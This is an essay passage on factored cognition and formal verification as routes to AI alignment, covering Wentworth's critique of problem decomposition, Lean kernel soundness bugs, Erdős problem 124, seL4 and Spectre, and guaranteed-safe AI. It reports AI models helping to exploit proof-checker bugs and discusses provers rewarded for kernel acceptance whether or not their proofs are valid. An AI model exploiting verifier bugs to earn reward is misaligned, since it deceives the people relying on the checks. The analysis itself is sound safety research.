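In 2022, John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argued that people are bad at dividing real problems into small, self-contained tasks, and that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people will have seen this. He said he was giving his uncharitable intuitions rather than his considered view, but he defended most of the argument in the discussion that followed.

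Wentworth's main explanation is that good ways of dividing a problem are scarce. People use the ones they know, such as production lines, but finding a new one is hard, and anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money. In his example, a business owner who doesn't know the law needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Both want a good contract, but Wentworth would expect a better one if the owner were also an expert in contracts. He reports seeing the same advantage in product designers who could write code.

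Another critic, who had worked on many engineering teams, described why such knowledge is hard to separate. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and build up overlapping knowledge. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change the software, or to realize that the customer needs something slightly different. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would miss these connections, and the project would fail.

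Wentworth also worries that a large tree would select for persuasive messages, whether or not they are true. Suppose someone deep in the tree ignores their question and sends back an urgent message for the person at the top. If it is persuasive, each level may pass it on. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would be the most likely to reach the top, even if everyone meant well. Nothing comparable happens in a formal proof, because the kernel accepts a lemma only with a proof.

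### The replies

Wei Dai questioned the comparison with companies because economists attribute large organizations' inefficiency mostly to their members' conflicting interests, while a tree of copies of one person would have few such conflicts and almost unlimited free labour. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

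Another participant gave an example that supports Wentworth on this point. During the pandemic, a group of housemates who trusted each other spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They saved much of that time by charging each person a fee for the infection risk they took. Their interests were already closely aligned, but they needed a simple way to tell each other how much risk an activity posed to the rest of the house.

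A second reply is that workers can ask for context. Each question could come with a link to the question above it, and workers could follow these links or ask what an unclear phrase meant. Over 99 per cent of the work in the tree could also go into checking, with several teams trying different approaches and criticizing each other. Wentworth responded that people who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fake usually can't tell whom to ask about it either. And if the person at the top has put the question badly, nobody below can know what that person meant.

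The experiments give mixed evidence on whether more context helps. Extra paragraphs helped Reppert and colleagues' model with the placebo questions, but the researchers knew what was missing because they had the right answers. When Shi and colleagues supplied context for each subtask, people's accuracy rose by over 30 percentage points on a set of questions about bias, but hardly at all across the whole study. Asking for context helps only when a worker notices a gap, and the judges of the banned film didn't notice theirs. The method also becomes more like ordinary teamwork as each worker needs more context.

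AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the trees would be far larger than any human organization. If each worker asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification would approximate a group of about 2¹⁰⁰ people, or 10³⁰, which could use strategies that no company can. Shah added that one model would do all the work, so an elaborate system of cooperation would only have to be designed once. Wentworth accepted this second point, though he thought researchers should test it with people. He was less impressed by the argument about size, because organizations usually work worse as they grow, and he saw no particular reason to expect the opposite at enormous sizes.

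The million-move solution to the Towers of Hanoi gives some support to Shah's hopes for scale. It does not support the hope that a large tree can find a good way to divide a problem, because the researchers had supplied the strategy.

### What the relay can settle

Wentworth cited Ought's relay programming as evidence for his view. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem. Shah replied that he had also expected poor results. Before anyone played, he had guessed that one of the harder problems would take more than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 ten-minute turns, and might never be solved. For an easier problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the earlier notes and solve it alone.

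A supporter and a critic both predicted the failure, so it does little to settle their disagreement. It does count against anyone who expected small groups of strangers to divide problems well without practice. If factored cognition is expected to fail in every experiment small enough to run with people, its supporters need another way to find out whether it works.

Wentworth's examples are good evidence that people rarely find clean divisions of unfamiliar problems, and that goodwill doesn't fix this. But they are anecdotes about people with ordinary jobs, and they don't show that no such divisions exist. One commenter objected that large companies achieve things no individual could. Wentworth replied that a hundred people also put in a hundred times as many hours, and that the test is whether they can succeed when nobody does a large part of the work.

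Wentworth also argued that solving AI alignment through factored cognition would require every subproblem to be divisible, so a single exception could make the plan fail. This is a strong objection to relying on factored cognition for everything, but not to using it for the parts of a problem that divide well. He was much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world.

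The replies give good reasons not to treat a tree of identical AI workers as an ordinary company, but they include no example of such a tree solving a hard problem that nobody already knew how to divide. The AI provers come closest because they often find their own lemmas, but their planners are given the whole theorem, and Lean rejects invalid proofs.

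## Where the unchecked part of the work ends up

Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody needs to reread its steps. But a reader still has to trust several things that no step covered, and so does anyone who relies on a question tree after every judge has answered. The unchecked residue differs between the two methods:

| Source of error | Formal proof | Factored cognition |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The formal statement, or a definition in it, has the wrong meaning | The wording of a question misleads whoever answers it |
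| Starting assumptions | The axioms contradict each other | Judges take something false for granted |
| The split | Covered by the kernel | The children don't suffice for the parent |
| Single steps | The kernel has a bug | A judge gets a leaf wrong |
| Combining the results | Covered by the kernel | The rule for combining answers is too strict or too lenient |
| The outside world | The formal model differs from the real system | Nobody raises the evidence that matters |

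In factored cognition, the unchecked part grows with the tree. Each new leaf needs another judgement, and each new split is another chance to miss a gap, as Ought's judges did with the film banned in China. In formal proof, the unchecked part grows much more slowly, because a proof with 10,000 lemmas relies on the same kernel as a proof with ten. A badly chosen definition does no harm if it appears only inside the proof. Readers do need to check the definitions that the theorem's statement uses, directly or through other definitions.

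### Statements with the wrong meaning

In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, because a function has to return some value for every input of the right type. Wayne, a programmer who has written about the convention, points out that defining 1/0 as 0 is consistent and that many theorem provers do it. In *Division and Mod by 0*, a discussion among users of the proof assistant Coq, one contributor argues that the convention has no drawback, because a formula proved for every divisor is also proved for zero, which an ordinary proof doesn't cover. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c is true in Lean even when c is 0, since both sides are then 0.

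This is a good defence of formulas that must hold for every input, but it doesn't cover claims that something exists. "Some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, which defines 1/0 as 0.

Conventions can do more damage in a premise. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so 1/2 is 0. Suppose a theorem about natural numbers a, b and c, all greater than 2, starts with the premise

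```text
1/(a − 1) + 1/(b − 1) + 1/(c − 1)  ≥  1
```

Each fraction is at most 1/2, so Lean rounds all three down to 0. The premise is therefore never true, so the theorem holds whatever its conclusion is. An AI prover could prove it in seconds, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

Successful compilation is therefore weak evidence that a statement has the intended meaning. Nearly all of Turing Agent's translations compiled, but the model Chen and colleagues used to review them rated only about 60 per cent as faithful.

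### Erdős problem 124

A premise much like this one appears in a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved in November 2025. Take the powers of 3, 4 and 7:

```text
1, 3, 9, 27, ...      1, 4, 16, 64, ...      1, 7, 49, 343, ...
```

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. For example, 20 is 16 + 4. Erdős asked this for any set of bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

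The proof is short. Put all the powers of all the bases in order, and let x be any power in the combined list. For each base d, the powers smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over the bases gives:

```text
sum of the smaller powers  ≥  (x − 1) × (sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1))  ≥  x − 1
```

So x is at most S + 1, where S is the sum of all the entries before it. If those earlier entries can make every whole number up to S, adding x makes every number up to S + x. The list starts with 1, so repeating this step eventually reaches every positive whole number. This last part of the argument is a known result called Brown's criterion. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's comment that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of that result.

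A harder version of the problem appeared in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. In that version, the bases have no common factor and the lists leave out the smallest powers, starting with 1. Without the 1s, nobody can write 1, 2 or 5 with the bases 3, 4 and 7, and the argument above fails at the first entry. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page from a collection of conjectures written in Lean, now states the two versions separately. It credits Boris Alexeev, using Aristotle, with solving the easier version and gives the harder one only as a conjecture.

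On the day the news spread, Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew Erdős's problems should first check that the formal statement was correct. About three hours after the question, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems, replied that Aristotle had correctly proved something Erdős asked in at least one source, but that it was the easier of two versions. He doubted that many people had thought seriously about it. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly in 1997.

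If Bloom's guess is right, the Lean statement was faithful to the text, but the text didn't match what Erdős had in mind. Comparing the Lean version with the English one more carefully would not have exposed this. But the proof works for every positive whole number, which makes the words "sufficiently large" unnecessary in the easier version, and a careful reader might wonder why Erdős had included them.

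### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel could affect every theorem, while a wrong statement affects only one. The developers of Coq (now Rocq) publish a list of critical bugs in its stable releases. The list for version 8.20 has 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones, going back to version 8.0. One bug let the system treat True and False as the same because of how it translated names into another programming language. Another made the system mix up the building blocks of a type that had more than 256 of them. The list also includes conflicts between axioms, such as one library's axioms about the real numbers contradicting an optional setting of the logic.

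For many bugs, the list records whether they also affect coqchk, a separate program that re-checks finished proofs. Four of the six unfixed bugs don't affect it. Two of those four can hide an unsafe setting from the command that lists a theorem's assumptions, but coqchk rejects the resulting file. Someone found an older bug by running coqchk on a large mathematical library. The list says people could have exploited that bug by mistake.

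Lean had a run of such bugs in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel never checked a certain kind of expression. Nanoda did check it, but a different flaw let the proof's expression through.

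Release notes from Lean (2026) describe this bug and several others, all of which could lead the kernel to accept a false theorem:

| Fixed | What went wrong | What still gave protection |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A malicious program running in the same process could trick the kernel | Comparator, a tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped some expressions in complicated type definitions | An up-to-date nanoda |
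| 21 August | The result of one comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Nanoda |
| 21 August | A counter in memory overflowed | Nanoda |
| 21 August | A test for whether something is a proposition gave wrong answers | Probably lean4lean, another checker; nanoda had the same bug |

The first August bug undermined the property that makes formal proof attractive, which is that each step can be checked on its own. According to Lean, the kernel could fail to recognize two expressions as equal when it compared them directly, then accept them as equal after comparing each with a third. The rules of the logic still allowed each step to be checked alone, but the kernel's answer depended on what it had compared before. A carefully built proof could exploit this dependence to derive a false statement.

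A second checker is a strong safeguard when its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but shared code or ideas weaken it. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its developers had copied that part of the design. The combined attack on Lean and nanoda shows that even independent checkers offer less protection against someone who looks for a proof that triggers bugs in both. The Lean project therefore recommends that anyone who might receive malicious proofs keep both programs up to date.

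AI models helped people find or exploit at least four of the five bugs in the table. This qualifies the earlier point that an AI prover's bad guesses waste only computing time. If a prover is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof, exploiting a kernel bug earns the same reward as finding a valid proof. By 10 August, Lean's developers had made 12 changes to the kernel, including fixes for five definite soundness bugs, two of which comparator would not have stopped.

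The unchecked part also includes the software beneath the kernel. Some releases of Lean used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, that could give wrong results in rare cases. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz episode, reports similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### An attack that the seL4 proofs didn't cover

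An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. The seL4 system is an operating-system kernel whose developers used Isabelle to prove that its code matches a formal specification. Klein (2009), the paper that announced the proof, lists what the proof assumed to be correct: the compiler, the assembly code, the startup code, cache management, and the hardware.

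The seL4 proof now needs fewer assumptions on some processors, where an automatic tool verifies the compiler's output. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes the remaining assumptions, including the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof also assumes that devices that write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The developers had to work out the conditions under which memory behaves as their model predicts. They proved that the kernel meets those conditions, but the proof doesn't establish that they found every condition, and here they tell readers "you have to trust us".

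A separate proof shows that secrets don't leak from one program to another. It assumes that the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can travel, which the developers acknowledge is false. The proof covers storage channels, such as one program reading something another has left in the kernel's memory, but not timing channels. If a task takes longer when a secret number is large, a program that measures the delay learns something about the number.

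The Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, use a timing channel. A modern processor guesses what a program will do next and starts working ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out what the processor fetched by measuring which data now arrives quickly. *Crisis*, a post from CSIRO, the Australian research agency where seL4's developers worked, acknowledged that an ordinary program could attack the kernel this way, though the developers believed they could easily harden it.

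The 2013 proof about seL4 had no errors, but it assumed that its model contained every channel. Heiser (2020) credits the proof with solving the problem of storage channels but calls timing channels an open problem. Better software alone can't close all of them. Sison (2026) cites tests of x86 and Arm processors that had no way to clear some of their internal state, which made certain timing channels impossible to close. Researchers are now adding timing requirements to seL4's proofs. If they succeed, they will replace the assumption that the model contains every channel with narrower assumptions about what the hardware can clear and when.

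### Guaranteed-safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this approach to AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof can instead establish a limit on the probability of harm.

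Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir, and the world model is:

```text
level tomorrow  =  level today + inflow − release
inflow is between 0 and 10,   release is between 0 and 12
```

The specification is that the reservoir's level never exceeds 100. The reservoir gains at most 10 units a day, and the AI releases 10 units a day when the level is above 90 and nothing otherwise. If the level is 90 or less, it can rise to 100 at most. If it is above 90, the reservoir loses at least as much as it gains, so the level doesn't rise. A reservoir that starts at 100 or less therefore never exceeds 100.

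The proof is easy to verify, and splitting it into two cases makes it easier still. But the world model leaves out the possibility that a storm could bring in 15 units or a fallen tree could jam the gates. The specification leaves out the village downstream, which might flood if 10 units are released at once. In all these cases people would be in danger even though the proof is valid. Someone has to know about storms, gates and the village, because checking the proof more carefully won't reveal them.

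Hydrologists can estimate a reservoir's largest likely inflow from long records, and two lines of mathematics are manageable to review. An AI system that advises millions of people would need a world model that predicts how those people respond, and a specification that defines harm. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write such models and human experts to audit them. The audit is then the hard part, and it looks much more like judging Ought's film reviews than like running Lean.

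### Whether the residue shrinks or moves

Supporters of formal proof say it gathers the remaining doubts where people can examine them. SeL4's developers say this of their own list of assumptions, which gives people a few small, specific points to examine instead of many thousands of lines of code. They also tell readers to worry more about those assumptions than about the proof.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine, whose behaviour is set by definition, but that only observation can show whether a physical computer behaves the same way. His paper caused an angry dispute among computer scientists, some of whom replied that nobody had claimed a proof could guarantee what a physical computer will do. Andrew Dickson applied a similar argument to AI in *Limitations on Formal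 Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He expects proofs about AI systems in the physical world to cover only rough approximations of that world, and thinks the most worrying threats are too complex to model well. For example, proving that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful would require a model of what any molecule it could make would do to a human body.

Spectre supports Fetzer's argument. The processors did something that the model left out, and no proof about the model could have revealed it. But people who used seL4 before 2009 already had to trust their processors, along with the compiler and every line of C. The proof removed some of these worries and left the need to trust the hardware unchanged. Its assumptions were also written down, so anyone who read them knew that timing was not covered.

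Formalization also adds new unchecked parts, because readers have to rely on the proof assistant's kernel and on the translation from English into Lean. Relying on the kernel is probably worthwhile, because everyone who uses Lean shares it, so one person's discovery of a bug protects all of them. It is harder to judge whether the extra translation is worthwhile. A group of experts can review a statement like problem 124 in a morning, but the main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment depends on several thousand definitions, so readers had little left to check only if they already trusted those definitions.

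Dickson's objection is strongest against guaranteed-safe AI. A one-line theorem about integers is far easier to review than its proof, so a formal proof clearly leaves less unchecked. But a world model detailed enough to cover an AI system's effects on society might be longer than anything the system produces, and harder to judge. Someone who accepts the system because of the proof would then have exchanged one text they can't evaluate for another. I expect the method to work for systems such as reservoirs and computer chips long before it works for a general assistant.

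In factored cognition, the unchecked part of the work is spread over the whole tree. To find out what the verdicts in Ought's film-review study were based on, a reader would have had to look at all 207 steps. The results also depended heavily on just two numbers, the percentile and threshold that turned judgements into verdicts, so even a very small unchecked part can account for much of the risk. Assurance 2.0 requires a list of remaining doubts in an attempt to gather the unchecked part in one place, but the list contains only the doubts that someone thought of.

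### Splitting the review of a specification

If the hard judgement is in the statement, people could try to decompose that judgement too. Turing Agent's review already does this in a simple way by looking for several specific kinds of change.

Chen and colleagues describe a more exact method from a benchmark called ShadowBench. It tests a formal statement against several smaller statements, called shadows, that are together equivalent to the intended claim. The formal statement has to imply every shadow, and the shadows together have to imply the formal statement. Suppose the intended claim is that 12 divides m, and the shadows are that 3 divides m and that 4 divides m. The statement "6 divides m" fails because it doesn't imply that 4 divides m, as m = 6 shows. The statement "24 divides m" implies both shadows but fails because they don't imply it, as m = 12 shows.

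This is a full split, and Lean can check both directions. A related method, BEq+, compares a new statement with a trusted one by trying to prove each from the other. A failed attempt is weak evidence of a mistake, because the prover may have missed a proof. Another system, Theo, tests new definitions by proving auxiliary lemmas about them, much as the leaders of the Liquid Tensor Experiment tested theirs with examples.

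Simpler tests can catch particular mistakes. For the premise about three fractions, a reviewer could look for one set of numbers that satisfies it and would find none. An AI prover can also help, since a three-line proof of a supposedly difficult conjecture is a good reason to reread the statement. In the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested running an AI system on a collection of formal conjectures and reporting, among other things, which ones it showed to be wrongly formalized.

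These methods make a review more reliable when the reviewer knows what the statement should mean. Each shadow is short enough to read closely, and nobody has to hold the whole definition in mind. But a person still has to decide whether the shadows cover everything that matters, and Lean can't check that decision because the intended meaning isn't written in Lean. Splitting a security review into servers and routers leaves the same kind of gap. A team reviewing seL4's confidentiality theorem could have written dozens of accurate shadows about what programs can read from memory, all of which the theorem would satisfy, and still have written none about time.
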